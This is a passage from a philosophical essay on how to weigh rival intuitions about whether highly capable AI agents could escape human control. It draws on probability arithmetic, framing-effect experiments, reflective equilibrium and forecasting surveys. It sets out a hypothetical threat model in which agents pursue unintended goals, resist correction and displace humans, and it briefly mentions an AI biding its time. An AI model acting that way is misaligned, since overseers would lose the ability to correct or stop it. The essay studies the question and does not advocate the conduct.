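| Fit with trusted methods of inquiry | Good, while scepticism would undermine those methods | Bad, because experimental science is against it |
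| Debunking explanation | No credible one | People confuse being solid with having no visible holes |

A side can be confident and still lose. The man with the brick loses even though he is confident and popular opinion is on his side. A believer in astrology also loses, even if no new information would ever change his mind.

McPherson puts the claim about torture somewhere in between. People are very sure of it and hardly anyone disagrees. But someone who gave up every moral belief could still accept physics and trust their eyes, and there are many credible debunking explanations of moral beliefs, such as disgust and self-interest. He concludes that the argument is much weaker than Moore's, though he doesn't conclude that error theory is true. His list has no fixed weights, so readers can disagree about the result. He also rejects the Moorean argument that a table exists, so the theory that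 nothing has parts is false. Some people told him they accept that argument, and he grants that if they are right, the argument about torture looks better too.

By these standards, a Moorean shift by either side is worth very little in the AI dispute. Both sides include confident people, but neither can appeal to general agreement. We could give up either intuition and keep most of our other beliefs. Each side also has a ready explanation of why the other would feel as it does even if it were wrong.

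### What coherence demands

Moore claimed more than he needed to. He said he was surer about the pencil than about any one of Russell's assumptions, but it would have been enough to be surer about the pencil than that all four assumptions were true. Kelly similarly says that the rational response to a valid argument may be to stop believing the *conjunction* of its premises. Each premise can be quite probable even if the conjunction is not.

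Probability theory puts a number on this. Here is an argument for the danger side with five premises:

1. Developers will build AI agents much more capable than people at almost everything.
2. Some of those agents will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Their makers will not notice in time.
4. The agents will be able to resist correction.
5. If all of that happens, people will permanently lose control.

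Together these five premises entail that people will permanently lose control. Suppose someone gives this conclusion a probability of 5 percent. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, so she must be at least 95 percent sure that at least one premise is false. That probability can't be greater than the sum of her doubts about each premise, so those doubts must add up to at least 95 percent. They therefore average at least 19 percent, so she must give at least one premise a probability of 81 percent or less.

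She can't be nearly certain of all five premises and still reject the conclusion. But coherence doesn't determine which premise she should doubt. She could give each a probability of 81 percent, or be certain of four and give the other 5 percent. Huemer, who sees AI as a calculating machine, would probably doubt the second and fourth premises most.

Giving all five premises 81 percent works only if no two of them would ever be false together. If the premises are independent of one another, five premises at 81 percent make the conclusion about 35 percent likely, and she can get down to 5 percent only by giving at least one premise about 55 percent or less. (Even at 5 percent, she is well over the 1 percent line and so accepts the danger claim.)

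The same arithmetic applies to the other side, whose position is also coherent. Someone who is 99 percent confident in each of the five premises has doubts that add up to 5 percent, so he must be at least 95 percent confident in the conclusion.

The calculation also exposes a weak step in Rinard's argument. Premises can be less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If an argument has five premises at 90 percent each, the probability that all five are true may be as low as 50 percent. The argument could then lose to a common-sense claim that starts at 85 percent, even though each premise is more credible than that claim. Rinard's conclusion still stands, because it requires only that some philosophical argument could win. But that argument would have to be short or have extremely strong premises.

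### Weighing one intuition against the other

Coherence doesn't settle how much an intuition should count. For that, we need to know how likely people would be to have the intuition if it were right, and how likely they would be to have it if it were wrong. The first probability divided by the second is the intuition's *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the intuition is no evidence, since people would be equally likely to have it either way.

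Suppose that exactly one of the two claims is true, the danger claim or the tool claim, and that they are equally likely before we consider anyone's intuitions. Then take some invented numbers:

| | Probability if its claim is true | Probability if its claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger intuition | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Tool intuition | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

Someone who feels both intuitions should multiply the starting odds by 2 in favour of danger, and then divide by 3 because the tool intuition points the other way:

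odds of danger to tool = 1 × 2 ÷ 3 = 2 to 3

That gives the danger claim a probability of 40 percent. This is the probability that the chance of losing control is at least 1 percent, not the chance of losing control itself.

Now suppose that people would feel the tool intuition just as often if it were false, perhaps because they get it from using spreadsheets, which would feel the same whatever future agents turn out to be like. The 0.3 becomes 0.9, and the ratio falls from 3 down to 1. The intuition is then no longer evidence, even though people feel it as strongly as before. The odds become 2 to 1, and the danger claim rises to 67 percent.

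The starting odds also matter. If someone starts out thinking the tool claim is nine times as likely as the danger claim and then uses the numbers in the table, they end up giving the danger claim a probability of about 7 percent.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two intuitions are independent given the truth. Once we fix which claim is true, learning that a person has one intuition shouldn't change the probability that they have the other. This assumption is probably false, since a person who pictures AI as a calculator is likely to have the tool intuition and not the danger one.

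Unless the two intuitions are independent, the numbers in the table allow a range of answers. If the danger claim is true, 80 percent of people feel the danger intuition and 30 percent feel the tool intuition, so between 10 and 30 percent feel both. If the tool claim is true, between 30 and 40 percent feel both. So for someone who feels both, the danger claim could be 20 to 50 percent likely. In the case where the tool intuition is no evidence by itself, the range is 64 to 73 percent.

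### When strength of feeling counts

This calculation leaves out the strength of an intuition, but it can be included. Suppose the danger intuition would be strong in half of the people who would have it if the danger claim were true, but in only a quarter of those who would have it if the claim were false. Then 40 percent of all people would have a strong danger intuition if the claim were true and 10 percent if it were false, a ratio of 4. The ratio for a mild danger intuition is only 1.3. Against the same tool intuition as before, a strong danger intuition raises the probability of the danger claim from 40 to 57 percent.

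But if half of the people in each group feel the intuition strongly, the ratio is 2 for strong and mild intuitions alike, so strength adds no evidence. Strong intuitions deserve extra weight only if people who have an intuition are more likely to feel it strongly when it is right than when it is wrong.

People often feel confident about intuitions that are wrong. McPherson reports that Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, writing in 1980, found ordinary reasoners robustly endorsing the gambler's fallacy, which leads people to expect tails after a run of heads, and warned that good arguments against it might not move them. Rinard mentions the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the others to show that it is empty and lets you switch. Most people feel sure that switching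 makes no difference, but it doubles the chance of winning, from one third to two thirds.

These puzzles mislead people, so they show that confident people can be wrong but not how often. On general-knowledge questions, people usually do better when they feel surer. However, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that confidence follows the popular answer more closely than the correct one. People who give the majority answer tend to be more confident than those who don't, even when the majority is wrong.

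Before we could trust people's confidence about AI, we would need to know whether most people get this kind of question right. Moore had seen and used his hands every day for decades, so he had many chances to find out if he was wrong about them. Nobody has similar experience with agents much more capable than people.

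## Does surviving a change of wording make an intuition more trustworthy?

Two statements in set theory give most people opposite intuitions, although each implies the other given the remaining standard axioms. The *axiom of choice* is the claim that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. The *well-ordering theorem* is the claim that you can arrange the members of any set so that every non-empty part of it has a first member. The axiom seems obviously true, but the theorem seems obviously false once you try it on the real numbers. Their usual order doesn't work, because the numbers greater than 0 have no first member (half of any candidate is smaller), and nobody has ever written down an order that does. Zorn's lemma is equivalent to both statements, and the mathematician Jerry Bona joked that nobody can tell whether it is true.

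The axiom of choice follows easily from the well-ordering theorem. If you put the members of all the sets together and arrange them as the theorem allows, you can pick from each set the member that comes first. Ernst Zermelo proved the converse in 1904. He used the axiom to pick one member of a set, then another from those left over, and so on through infinitely many stages until none were left. The order in which he picked them is a well-ordering of the set.

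Someone with both intuitions must therefore be wrong about one of them, unless they reject another axiom. Most mathematicians accept both statements. The theorem probably puts people off because they think that if such an order existed, somebody could describe it, but neither statement implies that.

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by a change in wording or order that leaves the facts the same. The set-theory case is not a pure example, because it takes a proof to see that the two statements are equivalent. But it suggests breaking the tie by trusting the intuition that survives rewording. If your judgment changes when the facts haven't, you were responding to the words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare this to travelling through mountains. If one peak looks taller from the valley and the other from the ridge,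 one of those impressions is wrong, and you can know this without knowing how tall either peak is.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72 percent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain programme, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

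Anyone who would choose differently in the two versions is making a mistake in at least one of them. As with Drescher's grid of numbers, the mismatch doesn't show where the mistake is. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was not obvious which preference people should give up.

Sometimes it is obvious. In another experiment, people made two choices:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
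- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 percent chose the opposite combination. Tversky and Kahneman then added up the amounts in each combination and showed the totals to a new group. The popular combination comes to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The unpopular one comes to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. All 86 people in the new group chose it.

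The added-up version deserves more trust because it makes a relevant fact easy to see. So an intuition can disappear under a new description because that description is better. When this happens, people should not go back to the old wording and treat the two versions as equally trustworthy.

### Are moral intuitions too easy to shift?

Most of the philosophical argument about framing effects concerns moral intuitions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make many of them untrustworthy on their own. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly like this:

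1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need independent support for them.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they are.
5. So in those circumstances we need independent support for them.

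Demaree-Cotton objects to the second premise. Eyesight sometimes misleads people too, and we don't call it unreliable for that reason. Reliability depends on how likely the frame is to *decide* the judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong gives 45 percent as an example of too high a probability of error, but Demaree-Cotton complains that he never calculates the probability for the experiments he cites.

Demaree-Cotton calculates how many people would make the same judgment under either framing. She starts with a story used by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Of the people who first read a version where the buyer was a stranger, 88 percent judged the lie worse if she was a friend. Of those who read the versions in the opposite order, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order would have changed the judgment of 22 percent of people but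 not the other 78 percent. Across 30 framing effects of this kind, an average of about 80 percent would have judged the same way. She is inclined to think that this is good enough for an intuition to count until something defeats it.

The 22 percent is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody would switch in the opposite direction. If 34 percent of people would switch in one direction and 12 percent in the other, the difference would still be 22 points, but 46 percent would have changed their judgment. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), including Sinnott-Armstrong, also reject the inference in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, because a difference between two groups is not the probability that the frame decides a given person's judgment. To measure that probability, experimenters have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types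 of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and think their results strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

People can also give the same answer under both wordings and be wrong. Suppose the wording decides the judgments of 20 percent of people on a yes-or-no question. Each of them is right under one wording and wrong under the other, so on average they are right half the time. Overall, 90 percent of judgments are right if everyone else is right, and 10 percent are right if everyone else is wrong. Demaree-Cotton calls such judgments about 80 percent reliable, but their accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

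McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. When separate groups read the two versions, their judgments differed on average by half a standard deviation, or by 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the smaller difference means that a random person from the group with higher ratings gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56 percent of the time. If the wording had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

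Small effects can add up outside the laboratory, where people meet a question in several frames at once. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection to her own argument and says that nobody has yet done the experiments that would settle it. If three frames each had an independent 20 percent chance of deciding a judgment, the chance that at least one of them did would be 49 percent, which is more than Sinnott-Armstrong's limit. But she also cites evidence that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. For example, order made no significant difference to how people judged pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Most people have much firmer views about that than about superintelligence, so intuitions about AI may be unusually easy to shift.

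### Do experts resist framing?

Perhaps training protects people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 by giving moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. At the end they asked about general principles. Demaree-Cotton lists the results, and these are the shares who agreed with each principle after one order and after the other:

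| Principle | Philosophers | Non-academics |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect | 62% / 46% | 46% / 53% |
| People who do the same thing with different results, by chance, deserve different punishments | 29% / 45% | 20% / 20% |
| Saving people by killing someone is worse than saving them by letting someone die | 54% / 58% | 52% / 44% |

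The order of the scenarios shifted philosophers' answers on the first two principles by 16 points, more than it shifted the answers of people with no academic training. On the third principle, order made only a small difference to philosophers' answers, and it was not statistically significant. Order also affected judgments about individual scenarios. In two dilemmas that compare harming someone with failing to help, it changed philosophers' answers by 12 and 13 points, and non-academics' by 16 and 11. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later experiment with five types of framing effect, in which both philosophers' and laypeople's judgments shifted.

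AI researchers' forecasts also change with the wording of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some researchers for the year by which an event had a given chance of happening, such as 50 percent, and others for the probability that it would happen within a given period, such as 25 years. The two sets of answers should have fit a single curve of probability over time, but they did not. The paper found an effect of this kind in every prediction question and simply averaged the two sets.

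### When the words carry information

It can be reasonable to change your mind when the wording changes, because speakers choose their words for a reason. Someone who calls a glass half empty often means that it used to be fuller. In the disease problem, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean *at least* 400. The certain programme would then be better in the first version than in the second, and it would be reasonable to choose it only in the first.

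Demaree-Cotton makes this objection to experiments that replace a character's name with "you". In one, by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, people judged whether someone must shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19 percent thought "you" must do it, but 53 percent thought "Jim" must. Demaree-Cotton points out that people know a lot about their own feelings and abilities and nothing about Jim's, so they may reasonably judge the two cases differently. But the philosophers in the same study shifted the other way: 36 percent thought "you" must shoot, and 9 percent thought Jim must. It is odd that the word "you" would push the two groups in opposite directions if it only gives people more relevant facts.

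The order of questions can carry information too. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that when one scenario changes people's judgment of the next, those people may just have learned something from the first. For example, a reader who reads about the well-ordering theorem first has a reason to look harder at the axiom of choice. They add that if sensitivity to order made intuitions unreliable, it would also make memory, testimony and careful reasoning unreliable, since what we learn first affects all of those.

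They are right about many experiments, but not all. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers had read the scenarios before they answered the questions about principles. Everyone then had the same information, but the order of the scenarios still affected their answers. So a better test is to let people see every version before they give their final answer, and count only the differences that remain.

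### The Müller-Lyer illusion

An impression can survive a change of wording and still be false, so surviving one is not enough to make an intuition trustworthy. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads on their ends, and the line whose arrowheads open outwards looks longer than the line whose arrowheads fold back over it. People have the same impression whether you ask them which line is longer, which is shorter, or which would take more ink, in any language. The impression persists even after they measure the lines.

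The Müller-Lyer impression survives rewording because the arrowheads cause it, and rewording the question doesn't remove them. When the arrowheads are erased, the lines look equal even though their lengths haven't changed, so the illusion does depend on something irrelevant. An intuition that survives rewording has passed a check for one source of error but may still have another. The Müller-Lyer impression would be just as stable if it were false as if it were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its stability is not evidence that it is true.

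Failing a change-of-wording test is more informative than passing it. If an intuition flips between two descriptions that give the same information, a person who has heard only one of them should trust it less. If it doesn't flip, it deserves a little more trust, and how much depends on how likely it was that wording was the problem.

### AI as agent, tool or companion

Wording could plausibly affect both AI intuitions. Hinton's phrase "alien beings" suggests an invasion, and even the word "agent" suggests something with plans of its own. The danger intuition might weaken if the same system were described as "a program that outperforms people at choosing the steps to a goal". Huemer's picture of a chatbot as multiplication and addition fits any program, including one that runs a company. The tool intuition might weaken if people heard what the arithmetic achieves, for the same reason that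 people changed their bets when they saw the totals.

Both descriptions of such a program can be true, but each leaves something out, and people may fill in the rest differently depending on which one they hear. Someone told about multiplication may assume that the system does nothing until a user types something. So if the intuition flips when the wording changes, that might be a framing effect or a sensible response to missing facts.

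No published experiment seems to reword the danger and tool claims themselves, and the closest ones measure other things. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), researchers at the University of South Carolina told students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several patients ended up in hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

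Among the 122 students in the final sample, the AI's average score was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. Averages are a poor guide here because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. A statistical model that accounted for this found that students with little experience of AI blamed the AI more in the agent version, but more experienced students did not. Familiarity with AI seems to have mattered more than grammar. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34.

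The two stories also differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version says outright that there was an error, and only the instrument version describes the patients' records as the company's data. Responsibility is also different from danger. You could hold a company entirely responsible for a machine that nobody can stop, or blame an AI for a mistake that its makers could quickly correct.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) instead assigned 470 people without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. One video explained how the models predict the next word, another explained what people can use them for, and the third presented them as companions that might truly connect with people. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language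 models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings for thinking and emotions, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The machine and tool videos didn't lower ratings below those of people who had watched nothing, perhaps because most of these people already saw the models as machines. In a second study of 604 people nine months later, the companion video again raised ratings. People who watched it and also answered quiz questions with a fictional AI's help gave lower ratings for thinking than people who only watched the video.

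These results show that people's views of an AI's mind are fairly easy to shift by a third of a point. But the videos differed in content, not just wording. Attributing a mind to an AI is also different from thinking it dangerous. Häggström's superintelligent Go player could do harm without having feelings, and a person can believe that a chatbot has feelings but is harmless. The tool video did affect one attitude closer to the dispute, since people who watched it trusted the models' answers more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7), but a person can trust an AI's answers without expecting its makers to stay in control of it.

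### Percentages and odds

A survey on extinction showed a far larger effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chances of various catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

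In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample a list of example probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails and a 1 in 300,000 chance of a person dying from lightning. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate had previously been 2 percent, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000.

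If "dangerous" means a chance of at least 1 percent, the median answer moved from one side of the dispute to the other. Extinction by 2100 isn't quite the same as losing control of highly capable agents, but that difference can't reasonably explain a factor of 600,000. We can't take either number as what these people really thought. Many of them probably had no definite estimate until asked, and then gave a number that seemed small on the scale they were given.

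The format may explain part of this. People seldom use percentages for events rarer than 1 in 100, while "1 in a million" is a stock phrase for something that won't happen. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people also misread the "1 in X" format, sometimes thinking 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. The institute writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until asked to think about one, and then overestimate it.

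But the institute both asked the second group for odds instead of percentages and gave them a list of examples, several of them extremely unlikely. Either change could have lowered the estimates. To separate the effects, somebody would have to give the examples to people answering in percentages and withhold them from people answering in odds.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who have thought about the question. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's experts and forecasters. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand.

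AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defends its percentages in its *FAQ*. It argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would answer 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Many researchers answered 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about AI's effects on society gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. AI Impacts also notes that the enormous drop has appeared only once, as far as it knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

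These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers meant one in a million, but they don't show that the researchers would stay at 5 percent if the format changed. In 2023 AI Impacts tried three wordings of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was always 5 or 10 percent. All three wordings asked for a probability in the usual way, so they didn't test the change of scale and examples that sharply lowered the public's estimates.

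Of the three wordings, the one that asked researchers how likely AI was to cause such an outcome in any way drew a median answer of 5 percent. The one that asked only about people's inability to control AI causing it drew 10 percent. Losing control is one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different researchers answered each version and most people choose round numbers, so the difference may mean little. But mentioning a loss of control may also bring the danger to mind.

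### A fair test of the two intuitions

A fair test would have to ask about the claim in dispute, which is how likely people are to permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI agents much more capable than themselves. Every version of the question should give the same facts about what the agents can do, what they can access, who supervises them and how developers test them. The versions would differ only in wording, such as "agent" or "software system", and "pursues a goal" or "is optimized for a result".

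Neither side should write all the versions. Each side could draft some, and the experimenters could use only those that both sides accept as equivalent before seeing any results. The experimenters could also borrow words from the public. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans and sorted most of them into 20 groups, including "tool", "thief", "brain" and "god". Testing these would show how much ordinary descriptions affect people's intuitions, though "thief" and "god" imply different facts and so couldn't count as equivalent.

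The experimenters should also ask the question in both directions. Someone who gives a 3 percent chance that people will lose control should give a 97 percent chance that they won't. The experimenters should collect half of the answers in percentages and half in odds, and test each format with and without examples. The examples should include common events as well as rare ones.

The same people should answer several versions, a few weeks apart and in random order, and then see them all together and give a final answer. Afterwards they should say what they took each version to mean. If "software system" led them to assume that a person approves every action, their lower estimate may be reasonable, and the experimenters need to fix the description before concluding that the intuition is unreliable.

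Counting how many people cross the 1 percent line would not be enough, because someone who drops from 60 to 2 percent has changed their mind a great deal without crossing it. The experimenters should also record the size of each shift, and compare people whose starting estimates are about equally far from the line. If either the danger intuition or the tool intuition shifts much more than the other between descriptions that everyone understood in the same way, that is a reason to give it less weight. If Hinton stays well above the line in every version and Huemer stays well below it, both intuitions have passed the test.

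## Does surviving reflection and debate count in an intuition's favour?

An intuition that survives any amount of rewording can still disappear once a person thinks it over or hears the case against it. So another way to break the tie is to trust whichever intuition people still have after calm thought and argument. The best-known version of this idea comes from ethics.

### Considered judgments

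In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked how anyone could justify a moral principle. He began with *considered judgments*, which are those people still hold after calm, informed reflection. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, because people in those conditions are more likely to get things wrong.

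The next step is to compare these judgments with general principles. Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding. She can add an exception to the principle or change her mind about the murderer. She then tries the result on other cases, and keeps adjusting both the principles and the judgments until they fit together. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*. It is *narrow* if she only tidies up the views she already had, and *wide* if she also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them. (Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added that some of the support must be independent of the judgments in dispute.)

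Rawls's filter would remove some judgments about AI on each side. The head of a company that sells AI chips stands to gain if people think AI is safe. People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe also have a stake, because their work matters far more if the danger is real. Filtering out fear is harder to justify, because fear is a normal response to danger as well as a source of mistakes. It seems better to ask frightened people again once they have calmed down than to ignore them.

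Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to rely on human judgment in ethics, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. This reason doesn't apply to whether people will lose control of AI agents. That is a question of fact, so our beliefs about it must fit what we observe as well as each other.

### Reflecting your way to an absurd view

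Even in ethics, coherence may not be enough to justify a view. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He is calm and confident, has nothing to gain, and has adjusted his principles until they fit his judgments. He has followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, but his view is still absurd. Kelly and McGrath conclude that it matters whether the judgments someone starts from are reasonable, not just whether they are considered.

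One reply is that a morality reached by calm reflection has to leave people calm enough to reflect, so it can't recommend terrifying everybody. But this only limits how many people someone may kill, so it doesn't refute a person who believes in killing only occasionally.

A better reply is that he should seek a wide equilibrium and listen to the arguments against him. But he may well do this without changing his mind, because he will judge each argument by the beliefs he already has, much as Häggström's paperclip machine evaluates any new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it.

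People on either side of the AI dispute could do the same. Someone who sees AI as a calculator can fit every new system into that picture, and someone who sees it as an alien mind can fit a well-behaved system into theirs by supposing that it is biding its time. Both can end up with coherent beliefs, so reflection can break the tie only if it removes false intuitions more often than true ones.

### Does thinking harder change the answer?

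In response to the experiments on framing, some philosophers say that surveys collect snap answers and that only careful judgments matter. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues tested this reply in *On second thought* (2021), which reports five experiments with more than 1,800 people. They prompted some participants to reflect, for example by making them wait before answering or asking for their reasons, and let others answer in the usual way. Both groups made much the same judgments.

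This result weakens both the defence of philosophers' intuitions and the tie-breaker. If reflection hardly ever changes people's minds, the fact that an intuition survives it is only weak evidence that the intuition is true. Suppose 90 percent of true intuitions survive reflection and so do 90 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so survival is no evidence of truth. If only 45 percent of false intuitions survived, the ratio would be 2.

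A few minutes' thought during a survey is not the same as years of study, but thinking longer may not help if the person has nothing new to think about. Many people ponder the Monty Hall problem and keep the wrong answer, though they could learn that switching is better by playing the game a hundred times with a friend.

Debate can give you an opponent who knows things you don't and wants to prove you wrong, which solitary reflection lacks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes a test of whether this helps people who already have strong opinions. Participants with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change judged whether various claims were true. Some followed a debate between two AIs, and others heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate.

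So on those subjects, surviving a debate is some reason to trust a belief. But the experimenters could discover this only because they already knew which claims were true, and nobody knows the answers to questions about AI agents that don't exist yet.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most thorough attempt to argue out the AI dispute took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 extinction tournament, recruited 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published an article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

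Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of them were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts in a relevant field. The other 11 participants, who were concerned about AI, were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

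The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind.

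Hardly anyone changed their mind. These are the estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI (GPT-4 had just come out), and only one mentioned learning about the historical record of extinctions. So most of the movement probably came from the news rather than the arguments.

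### Why the two groups stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

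Both arguments multiply probabilities, but they start from opposite assumptions about what happens by default. If five independent safeguards each have an 80 percent chance of working, there is a 33 percent chance that all five work. If a catastrophe needs five independent failures, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of a catastrophe is also 33 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether one working safeguard would be enough to save people or one failure would be enough to doom them, and we can't settle that by multiplying.

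Rosenberg and colleagues trace the difference to beliefs that go beyond AI. The sceptics thought a sudden end to humanity was unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

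The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are any good for predicting the future. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this difference might have little to do with temperament. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so anyone who predicts one has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

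Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with such good forecasting records is a bad sign. That is a reasonable point, but those records mostly come from questions that resolve within two years. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament thought carefully about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

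### A thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The organizers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. They gave these median estimates for each period:

| Period | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
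| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) Widening the range of outcomes accounts for part of the agreement, since the sceptics thought these outcomes far more likely than an existential catastrophe even in the period before 2100. Extending the period accounts for much of the rest.

The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three sceptics said never.

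The sceptics' median of 0.12 percent is far below the 1 percent line, but it doesn't show that they accept the tool claim, because it covers only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and only until 2100. A world in which AI ruled over a comfortable human population would not count as an existential catastrophe, but people in it might well have lost control. Some participants did not think AI displacing humans would necessarily be bad, and people might hand over power in a way they could take back. Even so, the median sceptic expected AI to gain that kind of power eventually, which is hard to reconcile with AI always staying a tool.

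### What would change their minds

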